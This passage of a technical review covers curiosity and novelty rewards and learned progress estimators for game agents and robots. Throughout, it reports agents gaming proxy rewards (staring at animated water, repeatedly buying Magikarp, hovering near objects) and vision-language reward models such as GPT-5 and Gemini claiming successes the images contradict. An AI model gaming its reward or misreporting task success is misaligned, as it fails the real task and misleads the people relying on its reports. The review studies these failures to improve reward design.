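The value of h depends on both the environment and the policy that produced the data. Rahaman and colleagues illustrate this with *kintsugi*, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. Suppose every run starts with a broken vase, and a restorer mends it with probability 0.1 at each step. The numbers from the first example then swap, and h falls by 1.30 when a vase breaks.

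Rahaman and colleagues call such policies "demonic", after Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature in physics that reverses the usual increase in disorder. Ideally, they would average over all possible policies, most of which are bad at mending vases, but this isn't feasible in most interesting problems. They instead use a random policy, which is unlikely to do anything so skilled by accident. But a random agent seldom gets far in a complicated environment, so its recordings provide little information about most of it.

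Recordings of a skilled policy are more useful for finding a progress proxy than recordings of a random agent, which mostly show what happens when nobody is trying. In recordings of a restorer, for example, mended vases look like progress. Comparing skilled and random recordings could remove some bad candidates. A clock rises in both, so a program could discard it, much as Patashu suggested for learnfun. Moisture in the tomato garden falls under a random agent but should stay high under a good gardener, which would mark it as something the gardener cares about.

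Rahaman and colleagues didn't test this comparison, and it would not remove every variable that rises as a side effect of skilled work. In the dishwashing videos, the water meter reading rises because people are washing dishes. It would rise much less in recordings of a robot moving at random, so it would pass the test, as would the stack of clean plates.

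## Curiosity and novelty rewards

The methods in the previous sections learned their proxies from recordings or from records of earlier play. An agent can instead earn reward for observing anything new or surprising as it acts. This is an *intrinsic reward*, meaning that it comes from the agent's own experience and uses no task score. Researchers often call it curiosity.

Novelty can stand in for progress when advancing is the main way to see something new. In Super Mario Bros., the scenery behind Mario is familiar, and he reaches new scenery only by surviving and moving right. The number of different places an agent has seen is a monotone variable because it never falls, and a reward of 1 for each new place is its difference reward. Nobody has compared this proxy with a recording of the task, and whether the proxy leads an agent toward the goal depends on the environment's layout.

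Oudeyer (2018) argues in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that curiosity helps people and animals solve problems with rare or misleading rewards, because it leads them to try many things that those rewards would not have encouraged.

### Counting and predicting

The simplest novelty reward counts visits. On the nth visit to a state, the agent receives

r = 1/√n,

so the first visit earns 1, the tenth 0.32 and the hundredth 0.1. Under this reward, unlike a level reward, waiting in the corridor soon earns very little. The trouble is that exact counts are useless for most video games. As Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, point out, an agent in a large environment visits most states at most once, which makes almost everything look equally new.

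Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded surprise instead. Their agent predicts what it will observe next and earns more the further off the prediction is. They didn't want it to predict every pixel, because an agent watching leaves in a breeze could never say where each leaf would be. The leaves would keep earning it reward even though they make no difference to it. The method therefore predicts a summary of the screen:

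1. A neural network φ turns each screen into a list of numbers, called features. It learns them by working out, from the features of two successive screens, which action the agent took in between.
2. A second network takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁).
3. The reward is the squared size of the error, multiplied by a constant c:

r = (c/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖².

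Leaves don't help predict the agent's last action, so step 1 doesn't train the features to represent them. With this reward alone, the agent crossed a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues, including Pathak, then tried prediction error on a much larger scale in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They trained agents in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two mazes. In the main experiments, the agents never received the score, which the researchers used only to grade them.

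In most of the Atari games, the score rose during training even though the agents weren't rewarded for it. Agents with features learned by Pathak's method beat random play in 75% of these games, and agents with features from an untrained network with random weights did so in 70%. Random play is a low standard, so these percentages show that rewarding surprise usually helped, not that the agents played well. In some games, though, their scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. Agents that predicted raw pixels did poorly everywhere.

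In some games, including Breakout, an agent rewarded for curiosity also scores well. Each brick the ball knocks out leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict, so the agent keeps hitting the ball and collects points as a by-product. The same reward would presumably encourage it to break vases, because the pieces would also be harder to predict. In Super Mario Bros., with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

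Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers deserve part of the credit, because they arrange their games so that seeking out new things guides a player through the task. If so, the game's layout conveys the designers' intent to the agent without any demonstration. Other environments lack this guidance, and even in some Atari games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agent did worse than random play.

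OpenAI's 2018 summary of this research describes a bowling agent that outplayed agents trained directly on a version of the score. The researchers think it bowled strikes because the scoreboard flashes after a strike, and the flashing is hard to predict. In Pong, an agent playing against the computer opponent tried to prolong the game instead of winning. When agents controlled both paddles, their rallies became so long that the emulator stopped responding properly.

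The agents also learned to avoid dying, although nothing penalized death. Burda and colleagues deliberately removed the end-of-episode signal because it can reveal part of the task. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without that signal, death only returns the agent to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and predicts well, so it earns less reward there than from the more surprising screens farther on. This incentive would disappear in a game that restarted somewhere new.

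### The television in the maze

Prediction error has a known weakness that the researchers hadn't observed in these games, so they built a test for it in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching it. The agent never found the goal with the task reward alone, but with curiosity added it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

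The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, because the agent could keep earning curiosity rewards by staying in front of the screen and changing channels. OpenAI compares the agent to a gambler at a slot machine. In long enough runs, the agents still sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

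Pathak's features were supposed to filter out irrelevant noise, but they didn't prevent this, probably because the agent had a remote control. A changed picture shows that the agent pressed the button, so the features have to represent the picture, and the next picture is still random.

An agent rewarded for its prediction error can keep earning reward from a coin toss indefinitely. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. Suppose the squared error for a new room is 1 on the first visit and halves with each later visit. The fourth visit earns only 0.125, so from then on the agent earns more by tossing the coin.

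Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 1991, which was to reward *learning progress* instead of error. One way to write it is

r = error before learning − error after learning.

In the example, the agent earns 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125 from the room as its error halves. It earns nothing from the coin once it has settled on a prediction of 0.5, because further tosses don't improve the prediction. This method separates the unknown from the unknowable, but it is hard to put into practice because the program has to measure how much one experience improved a large network that is also learning from many others. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do this.

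### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, one of the methods that the NetHack researchers compared with their own, avoids the coin's trap by changing what the agent has to predict. It uses two networks. The *target*, f, has random weights that never change. The *predictor*, f̂, trains on the screens the agent encounters and learns to give the same output as the target. For a screen x, the reward is

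r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

Random network distillation trains a predictor network to match the output of a fixed, randomly initialized target network. The target's output has no meaning, but it is always the same for the same screen. The predictor matches it well on screens like those it has trained on and badly on others, so the error measures how unfamiliar a screen is. Burda and colleagues checked this by training predictors on images of handwritten digits, mixing zeros with one other digit. The error on the other digit fell as the number of its training examples rose.

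Random network distillation rewards an agent according to how badly a predictor network matches the output of a fixed, randomly initialized target network on each observation, so the agent doesn't have to predict the future. Once the predictor has learned the target's output for both faces of a coin, the agent gets almost no reward for another toss, however random it is. The predictor can also have the same design as the target, so the target's output is never too complicated for it to learn. For these reasons, OpenAI called the method "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

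The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in a maze of 24 rooms per level. Points are so far apart that ordinary reinforcement learning makes little headway. With no access to the score, an agent rewarded for novelty consistently found more than half of the rooms. The researchers also trained agents on the score with different bonuses:

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Pitfall! |
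|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| Score and next-screen prediction error | 400 | 33 | 0 |
| Score and random network distillation | 8,152 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

To stop agents from memorizing button sequences, the controller sometimes repeated the previous action. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. Like a noisy television, this randomness kept earning the prediction-error agent a bonus, so it went back and forth between two rooms and scored lower than an agent with no bonus.

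Burda and colleagues let the novelty reward, but not the score reward, carry on past the end of a game. If the score reward carried on too, an agent could collect points near the start, die on purpose and collect them again.

The successful agent had strange habits too. Once it had earned all the points it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a rolling skull, moving in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that these situations remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to get into. This is compatible with the earlier agents' avoidance of death. Dying returns an agent to the start, which it sees in every game, but it sees few narrow escapes because most attempts fail.

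Novelty rewards also worked poorly when the agent had to pass up an early reward for a later one. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. To finish, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors, which means leaving some nearer doors shut. Opening a near door immediately earns points and usually reveals something new. The reward for saving a key comes much later, and the agent rarely found the right plan.

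### Noise the agent can trigger

The target network gives a fixed output for each image, so the predictor can learn the outputs for both faces of a coin, and random flips alone no longer keep its error high. A television that shows a new picture every time still does, because the predictor has not been trained on those pictures.

*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young et al., 2022) showed that an action that produces random observations can trap agents using random network distillation. In a small grid world of connected rooms, an action that otherwise did nothing replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. The agents explored poorly with this noise, though they explored well without it. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an added action that replaced the next game frame with random photographs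 also trapped the agents.

Their repair keeps prediction error but subtracts the part that the agent expects to be noise. The network predicts the next observation, μ, and also a variance for each number in it, which says how far off the prediction is likely to be. The reward is

r = ‖sₜ₊₁ − μ‖² − b · (sum of the predicted variances),

where b sets the size of the discount. For the coin, the network learns to predict 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. With b = 1, the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

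The network could make everything look like noise by predicting enormous variances, so its training has to discourage that. For a single number with squared error e and predicted variance v, the network minimizes

e/v + k · log v.

A larger v shrinks the first term but increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = e/k, so with k = 1 the best variance for the coin is 0.25. A smaller k raises the best variance, so the network treats more of the error as noise.

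The table compares the rewards in principle, after the agent has had plenty of experience of each situation.

| Reward | Familiar, unchanging room | Coin toss | Television with endless new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Almost none | Almost none | Stays high |
| Prediction error | Almost none | Stays at 0.25 | Stays high |
| Learning progress | None | None | None |
| Random network distillation | Almost none | Almost none | Stays high |
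| Prediction error minus expected noise | Almost none | None | None, if the variances are right |

The condition in the last cell mattered in the grid world with noise, where the corrected agent visited 92 new states with k = 0.1 but only 5 with k = 1. The Mario results were less sensitive to k. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that predicted variances can be unreliable for unfamiliar observations, which are the ones a novelty reward has to score. In Mario and Space Invaders without added noise, random network distillation and Pathak's method did better than the corrected agent, which predicted raw pixels.

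The Atari game Bank Heist contains a natural trap of this kind. The player drives around a maze robbing banks while police cars give chase, and each time the car leaves through the side of the maze, the banks reappear in random places. An agent using Pathak's method drove in and out forever, dropping dynamite whose explosions it also couldn't predict. The corrected agent avoided the trap, and in some runs it explored the maze extremely well, having found that the police don't chase a driver who robs no banks. Removing the noise improved the agent's exploration, but it still had no reason to rob banks.

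Other papers address different weaknesses of random network distillation. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the reward depends on the target's random initialization and fades as the predictor learns to match the target everywhere. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which the paper acknowledges may not hold for similar states. Neither method directly addresses the television's endless new pictures.

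### Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, takes many hours to finish. Players catch creatures called Pokémon, raise their levels by fighting, and travel between towns to challenge gym leaders. Peter Whidden trained agents to play the game and presented them in the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). He had to combine several proxies, and most of them went wrong in some way.

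The developer first rewarded the agent for seeing new screens. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agent earned a point whenever the pixels differed noticeably from what it had seen before. Slightly animated water kept producing new pixels, so the agent stood and watched it. The same reward gave it too little encouragement in Mt. Moon, a cave with similar-looking passages that every player has to cross to reach the second gym, and it never found the way out.

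An agent rewarded only for seeing new things also ran away from every fight. Whidden therefore added a reward based on the combined levels of the Pokémon in the agent's party. At a Pokémon Center, where players heal their party, the agent deposited a few of its Pokémon in a storage computer. The combined level fell sharply, and the agent lost a lot of reward. It then avoided Pokémon Centers altogether and so stopped healing its party.

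Ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to explain this avoidance, which GamesRadar likens to trauma. Suppose a party has levels 12, 10 and 8, and the agent deposits the last two. The total drops from 30 to 12, so under a difference reward the agent loses 18. Withdrawing them would earn the 18 back, but an agent that stays away can't discover this. A gains-only reward would remove the penalty, but the agent could then collect reward endlessly by depositing and withdrawing, much like the shuttling in the corridor. Rewarding only new highs in the total would avoid both problems.

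The level reward also encouraged a bad purchase. A salesman near Mt. Moon offers a Magikarp, one of the weakest Pokémon in the game, at a high price. Buying it adds five levels to the party at once, and the agent did so more than 10,000 times during training.

In a later version of the code for *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red*, PWhiddy replaced screen novelty with a reward for reaching new map coordinates. Animated water does not change the player's coordinates, and passages that look identical have different coordinates. This version gets through the cave to the next city, Cerulean, though it also includes other changes.

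In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis, Whidden and colleagues (2025) measured what each proxy contributes. Their agent received 2 points for each event, such as beating a trainer or completing a step of the story, 0.005 for each new coordinate in an episode, and additional points for healing and levels. The researchers removed or changed one reward at a time and compared the agents with 30 games by skilled people on seven milestones early in the game.

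| Player | Average milestones, out of 7 | Coordinates visited |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with no reward for new coordinates | 0.00 | 35 |
| Agent with the standard reward | 4.19 | 4,275 |
| Agent with ten times the reward for new coordinates | 1.04 | 3,284 |
| People | 7.00 | 1,997 |

Without the novelty reward, the agent hardly left its starting point. With ten times the standard novelty reward, 40 new coordinates were worth as much as one event, instead of 400, and the agent avoided fights and menus to save time for walking. It rarely beat even the first gym leader. It also saw fewer places than the standard agent, probably because each completed event extends the episode by 2,048 steps and it completed few. Exploring is necessary in this game, but people reached every milestone while visiting less than half as many coordinates as the standard agent, so past a certain point more exploring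 is a sign of being lost.

The healing reward was 2.5 times the fraction of health that a Pokémon regained, with no penalty for losing health. Losing and regaining half of one Pokémon's health therefore earned 1.25, as much as visiting 250 new coordinates. Agents that started with Bulbasaur, which can drain health from its opponent, exploited this by fighting bats in Mt. Moon that also drain health, so the fights went on almost endlessly. These agents healed 399 times per episode on average, compared with 13 for the standard agent, and none reached Cerulean. When the researchers removed the healing reward, 26% reached Cerulean.

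Removing it from the standard agent, which starts with a different Pokémon, lowered the average slightly, from 4.19 to 3.94 milestones. Agents that no longer visited Pokémon Centers had to walk back from the beginning whenever their whole party fainted. Removing the level reward raised the average to 4.60, and the strongest Pokémon still reached about the same level. Results varied a lot between runs, so this difference may be due to chance, but the agents apparently didn't need a reward for levels. Most events in this part of the game are fights, which raise levels anyway.

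A novelty reward also depends on the agent's past, which a single screen may not show. The same spot gives a reward on the first visit and none on the second, and an agent without a record of its visits can't tell which one this is. Pleines and colleagues gave their agent a small map of visited coordinates. *Observations* reports that in a related project, the agent was more likely to keep revisiting the same areas and never progress without such a map.

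That project has since produced an agent that can beat the game with scripts handling certain parts. *Results and Concluding Thoughts* reports that the agent has won with each script removed separately, but not yet reliably with all of them removed. It calls optimizing for exploration "super powerful, but hard to tune". In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) still describe agents that get stuck repeating actions, open menus over and over or wander aimlessly. They added explicit defenses against loops and menu spam, and gave their agent only the opening tasks of the game, up to the first battle with the player's rival.

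### Novelty in text

Language models can play Pokémon Red without a novelty reward. *Results and Concluding Thoughts* mentions Anthropic's Claude, which played the game without being trained on it by reinforcement learning and had most likely seen text about Pokémon in training. Such a model doesn't need trial and error to learn basic facts, such as that caves have exits.

A novelty reward could still be useful while a model is learning to solve problems, since a model that always tries the same approach gets no information about the others. But the model writes the text being scored, so it could always earn the reward by writing a long string of random letters, which is almost certain to be new and hard to predict.

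Counting only final answers removes the random letters but leaves a similar problem. Suppose a math question has one correct answer, which earns 1, and the nth appearance of any answer earns a bonus of b/√n. After the model has given the correct answer 100 times, giving it again earns about 1 + 0.1b, while a new wrong answer earns b. The correct answer earns more if b = 1 (1.1 versus 1), but the wrong answer earns more if b = 2 (2 versus 1.2), and the supply of new wrong answers is unlimited. Giving the bonus only for correct answers, such as those reached by a new method, would remove this incentive, but it wouldn't help the model before its first correct answer, when it most needs to explore.

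## Robots: progress scores learned from video

The Pokémon agents could get rewards from map coordinates and levels that the game stores. A robot opening a real drawer has only its cameras, the position of its arm and perhaps a person who notes at the end whether the drawer is open. To give the robot feedback during the task, researchers train a progress estimator, a model that uses the camera images to estimate how far the task has advanced.

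Videos of successful attempts are convenient training data because each frame's position in the video serves as its label, with no manual annotation needed. Most progress estimators trained on these videos assume that later frames show states closer to completion. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume in *Rank2Reward* that the demonstrations are optimal and that an optimal demonstration moves steadily toward the goal.

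### From frame order to a number

Suppose a ten-frame video shows a robot putting a cup on a shelf. Several methods can turn the order of the frames into something a model can learn.

**Time labels.** The simplest label is the frame number divided by the length of the video,

p_t = t/T,

so the fifth frame gets 0.5. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, train a model to predict this number from the frames so far. People often leave the camera running after they finish, so the team checked ten recordings from each data source to find out where the task really ended. Otherwise a cup that has stood on the shelf since frame eight would count as only 80% done at that point.

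**Ranking.** Rank2Reward uses only the order of the frames. A network gives each frame a number u, and the probability that frame i comes after frame j is

P(i after j) = e^u(i) / (e^u(i) + e^u(j)).

If u is 1 for frame three and 3 for frame seven, the network gives an 88% probability that frame seven came later. T-REX used the same formula to compare whole recordings. Labels based on order don't depend on pace. A demonstrator who carries the cup very slowly changes the time label of nearly every frame but not the order of the frames. However, the order alone doesn't show how much progress lies between two frames.

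**Temporal distance.** TimeRewarder, which Liu and colleagues developed, predicts how far apart two frames are as a fraction of the video:

d(u, v) = (v − u)/(T − 1).

The distance from frame three to frame six is 3/9 = 0.33, and from frame six back to frame three it is −0.33. The NetHack researchers trained a similar network on pairs of screens up to 10,000 steps apart, but then used it on screens eight steps apart. Liu and colleagues avoid most of this mismatch by choosing pairs n frames apart with probability proportional to 1/n. Training therefore includes many pairs of neighboring frames, which are the pairs the network scores when it supplies the reward.

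**Scores from vision-language models.** A vision-language model takes both pictures and text, so it can read an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and doesn't need to learn a separate score for every task. Robometer and RoboReward are both models of this kind. Liang and colleagues describe RoboReward as giving marks from 1 to 5. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a short explanation of what has changed since the last frame and then give a percentage between −100 and 100. One can also ask a general-purpose model such as GPT-5 for a percentage without training it further.

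SOLE-R1 receives its own previous answer along with the new frames, so it could simply add a little to the last score regardless of what the frames show. Schroeder and colleagues sometimes withheld the previous answer during training so that the model had to use the video.

### When later does not mean closer

Demonstrators pause, drift off course and try again. In this invented example, a person guides a robot as it puts a peg into a hole:

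| What the robot does | Change in time label | Change in distance left |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches the hole | +0.2 | 4 cm less |
| Pauses | +0.2 | None |
| Drifts sideways | +0.2 | 2 cm more |
| Lines the peg up again | +0.2 | 5 cm less |
| Pushes the peg in | +0.2 | 3 cm less |

The time label treats all five steps alike. A trained model won't reproduce all these errors, since it can't give identical pictures different scores based on when they occurred. Drifts in random directions also tend to cancel out over many videos, but habits that demonstrators share don't. If most demonstrators overshoot the hole and come back, the overshoot looks like a normal part of reaching it.

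Progress is also hard to score when a robot has to search. A robot looking for a cup has made progress after opening two empty cupboards, because it has ruled out two places. But a picture of an open, empty cupboard looks the same whether or not the robot has checked the others. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that progress depends on the history of the task and isn't directly visible in a single frame.

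Liu and colleagues work through a similar case. A hand reaches for a drawer, opens it, puts something in and draws back. The same picture of the hand in front of the drawer appears four steps from the end and again one step from the end. A model that sees one frame at a time will predict the average, 2.5 steps, for both. Its estimates of the steps left are then 5, 2.5, 3, 2, 2.5 and 0, instead of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A reward equal to the drop in the estimate would be 2.5 for reaching toward the drawer and -0.5 for the next step of the task.

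Giving the model several recent frames can separate the two visits, because the hand is moving in different directions. A short history may not be enough for stirring a pot or wiping a table, since the tenth stroke can look just like the second. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say in *PROGRESSOR* that their estimator isn't suitable for such cyclic tasks.

### Reversed clips and real failures

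A model trained only on videos of successes has no examples of a task going backward. The simplest remedy is to play part of a video in reverse. If a ten-frame video shows a cup being put on a shelf, playing frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 makes the cup appear to move back away from the shelf, and the time labels rise to 0.4 and then fall to 0.2. Robometer and SOLE-R1 both train on clips like this. TimeRewarder gets a similar effect by training on pairs of frames in reverse order, labeled with negative distances. When Liu and colleagues removed these pairs, performance dropped sharply on two simulated tasks, pushing with a stick and putting a ball through a hoop. Failed grasps are common in both tasks, and without the reversed pairs the model scored them as partial successes.

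Reversed clips still contain only pictures from successful attempts, so they never show failures such as a gripper closing on air beside the cup. Schroeder and colleagues therefore took demonstrations in a simulator and inserted random movements, after which the robot either failed or recovered. They spread the failures evenly over the stages of each task. For picking up an object, a quarter of the examples fell at each of four levels, from never approaching the object to lifting it. Because the simulator records where everything is, they computed the labels from the distances between gripper, object and goal rather than from time.

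A version of SOLE-R1 trained without these failures, but still with reversed clips, led to many more cases of reward hacking. Robots learned to raise the score just by hovering near an object or lining up with it.

Outside a simulator, nobody knows what progress score to give each frame of a failed attempt. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by training Robometer to predict which of two videos better carries out the instruction. In training, a success ranks above a failure, a forward clip above a rewound one, and a video of the right task above a video of another task. Both videos have eight frames so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality, a shortcut that distorted the Atari rewards.

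They tested three versions of the model on videos from scenes that weren't in its training data. The videos showed six kinds of robot or hand, three of them new to the model:

| Training | Agreement with frame order | Ranking of attempts | Final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Time labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Both, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

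The second column is the correlation between score and time in successful videos. The third is the share of pairs of attempts that the model ranked correctly minus the share it ranked incorrectly. Without ties, 0.31 would mean that the model ranked about 66% of the pairs correctly, and 0.64 would mean 82%. The repairs doubled this measure and quadrupled the gap between success and failure, but barely changed the correlation with time. The model trained on time labels alone already ordered frames in successful videos very well, but it gave bad attempts nearly the same final score as good ones.

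### Stages and remaining distance

Other repairs change the labels of the demonstrations. One method, SARM, divides a task into stages, assigns each stage a share of the progress and lets the label rise steadily within the stage. Suppose a person takes 12 seconds to pick up a cup and place it, and spends 8 of them fumbling for a grip. Labels based on elapsed time would assign two thirds of the progress to the fumbling. With three stages of equal value, the gripping stage would get one third however long it took. Stages limit the error but don't remove it, because the label still rises during the fumbling.

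Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Actions Contribute Equally*, replaced elapsed time with remaining distance. Their method, PRIME, works as follows:

1. Treat every moment of every demonstration as a point on a map.
2. Connect moments that follow one another in a video. Also connect moments from different videos if the robot is in nearly the same position and the cameras show nearly the same scene.
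3. Give each connection a length, based on how far the gripper and its fingertips move.
4. Find the shortest route from each point to a successful ending. Its length, d, is the label.
5. Measure the progress of a short sequence of H actions as d(s_t) − d(s_{t+H}).

In the peg example, these labels give 4, 0, −2, 5 and 3. The routes must follow movements that the robot made or could easily make, so a straight line through a wall doesn't count as a short way to the goal. The researchers had a robot try the connections between videos, and more than 99.4% worked.

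They then used the labels to choose which steps a robot should imitate, sampling those with more progress more often. The table gives success rates over 30 attempts on the two hardest of their four real tasks. "Noisy" demonstrations were too poor for plain imitation, and "expert" ones were good enough but still contained mistakes.

| Task and demonstrations | Plain imitation | Time labels | Stage labels (SARM) | Robometer | PRIME |
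|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight peg, noisy | 20.0% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Tight peg, expert | 66.7% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Charger, noisy | 10.0% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Charger, expert | 46.7% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 66.7% |

Time labels did worse than ignoring progress, both here and on the two easier tasks. A model that predicted time perfectly would give every step of a video the same progress, so selection within that video would be no different from plain imitation. The harm therefore probably comes from the model's errors, which made some steps look better than others for reasons unrelated to the task.

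PRIME also misjudges some useful behavior because its distance measures movement. It records no progress while a robot waits for a kettle to boil, and it counts checking an empty cupboard as a detour. These faults are minor for inserting a plug, where the goal is visible and success depends mostly on the gripper's position.

### Training a robot on nothing but the score

Reinforcement learning puts much more optimization pressure on a progress score than choosing demonstrations does, because a robot trained on demonstrations only imitates things that people did. Schroeder and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with a progress score on 40 tasks, including opening drawers, turning knobs and picking up cans, in four simulators and on a real robot arm. The robot began with random movements and received only the progress score, with no true reward, success signal or demonstrations.

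With SOLE-R1 as the reward, robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 using GPT-5 and 5 using Gemini. Specialized models that don't write out their reasoning, including Robometer and RoboReward, led to almost no success except on four tasks in one of the simulators, where the rates were above 40%. An attempt counted as a success if the robot met the success condition at any moment, so lifting a can and then dropping it still counted.

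The researchers also compared perceived success with true success. For perceived success they took the highest progress score in each episode, and for true success the highest true reward, which the robot never saw. Two kinds of failure stand out:

- **High perceived, low true.** The robot has found a way to raise the score without doing the task. This is reward hacking, and it was the main way in which GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed.
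- **Low perceived, low true.** The score correctly stays low, but it is too flat or noisy to show the robot what to try next. Most of SOLE-R1's failures were of this type. Robots hovered near an object, tapped a handle again and again, or kept regrasping something without moving it.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure to one main cause:

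| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell what state an object was in | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on a scene that resembled success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Saw a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The first three rows list SOLE-R1's recurring errors. A latch may release or a button click between two of the model's input frames, so the score doesn't change even though the robot did the right thing. A peg may look fully inserted from one camera while the gripper blocks the view of the other. SOLE-R1 usually gives ambiguous scenes a low score, which makes it harder to exploit but also withholds reward from near misses that the robot could have learned from. The third error is giving partial credit for appearances,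 for example when the gripper is next to a handle but hasn't pulled it. These scores usually stayed moderate and didn't reach 100%.

Schroeder and colleagues describe the three errors as common to all the models, but their own count shows a different leading error for the general-purpose models, GPT-5 and Gemini, which most often reported successes that the pictures contradicted. They mistook a blocked view of an object for a lifted object, or a gripper close to an object for a grasp. Gemini made these mistakes despite instructions to avoid overestimating progress when unsure. A robot in training can learn to produce such misleading views.

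The written reasoning seems to help SOLE-R1 notice small changes. Without it, the model's scores had long flat stretches, and robots failed more often because they lacked a signal. Removing general training on spatial relations and changes between pictures lowered overall success and increased reward hacking.

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is limited partly because both models date from 2025, and newer ones may interpret images better. Both models also received fewer images, the current and previous frames from an outside camera, although the researchers chose this setup because it gave them their best results. Each experiment on the real robot ran only once.

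### Easier starts

Other teams report much better results for learned scores, largely because their robots had more help. TimeRewarder brought robots close to perfect success on nine of ten simulated tasks within 200,000 steps, and it beat the benchmark's hand-written reward on nine. But it learned from 100 demonstrations of each task, and the robots also received a true signal when they succeeded. Such a signal reduces the damage when a learned score goes wrong halfway through a task.

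Liang and colleagues used Robometer to improve a robot policy that already succeeded 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of practice, it succeeded 85% of the time on a one-stage task, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the reward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The score also determined when an attempt ended, so these mistakes cut attempts short and reinforced the wrong behavior.

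These results are compatible with Robometer's poor performance in the SOLE-R1 tests. A competent policy mostly encounters situations like those in the training videos, but a robot that starts with random movements spends its early training in situations that no demonstrator recorded. Each team's model also won its own comparison, so the exact margins are less reliable than the general pattern.

### Correcting the score during training

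An estimator trained only on expert videos can give arbitrary scores to situations that those videos don't show. Yang and colleagues show this in a small maze with two walls, where the agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the opposite corner. They trained the ranking network on 20 demonstrations and plotted its score for every position. Some positions that no demonstrator had visited scored highly, and an agent that always moved toward a higher score might not reach the goal.

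Rank2Reward therefore adds a classifier that learns to tell the expert's frames from the agent's. If D is the classifier's probability that a frame came from an expert, and p is the probability that it shows progress since the start, the reward is

r = log p + α · [log D − log(1 − D)],

where α sets the weight of the classifier. A place that scores highly but looks unlike anything in the demonstrations now earns less. In the maze, the combined reward led around the walls.

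PROGRESSOR corrects the progress score itself. Ayalew and colleagues train a model to predict where a frame lies between a starting frame and a goal frame. While the robot practices, they keep training the model on expert videos and also use *push-back*, which trains it on the robot's own frames with 0.9 times the model's current estimate as the new target. If the robot finds a trick that scores 0.8, and the model learns each target exactly, the score falls to 0.72, then 0.65, and reaches 0.28 after ten rounds. Training on expert videos keeps scores up for the situations they show, but the trick isn't among them, so its score keeps falling.

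Removing push-back made the results clearly worse on hard tasks such as opening a door and hammering. On two easier tasks, opening a drawer and reaching for a position, the version without push-back still beat every competing method. Push-back even seemed to harm performance on the reaching task. The robot quickly learned to succeed, but its returns then declined more than they did without push-back. The researchers suspect that push-back was penalizing behavior that had become almost as good as the expert's.

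A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a frame at the goal has an expert label of 1, and the model's score m converges to an average of this label and the push-back target, 0.9m, weighted by the number of expert and robot frames. If there are equal numbers of each, m = (1 + 0.9m)/2, which gives 0.91. But a robot that has learned to reach the goal spends most of its time there, and these extra frames lower the score. With nine robot frames for every expert frame, m = (1 + 9 × 0.9m)/10, which gives 0.53.

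Rank2Reward's classifier carries a similar risk. It lowers the reward for anything unlike the demonstrations, whether it is a trick or a better way to do the task.

### Levels, differences and ProgAgent's guarantee

These systems turn their scores into rewards in different ways:
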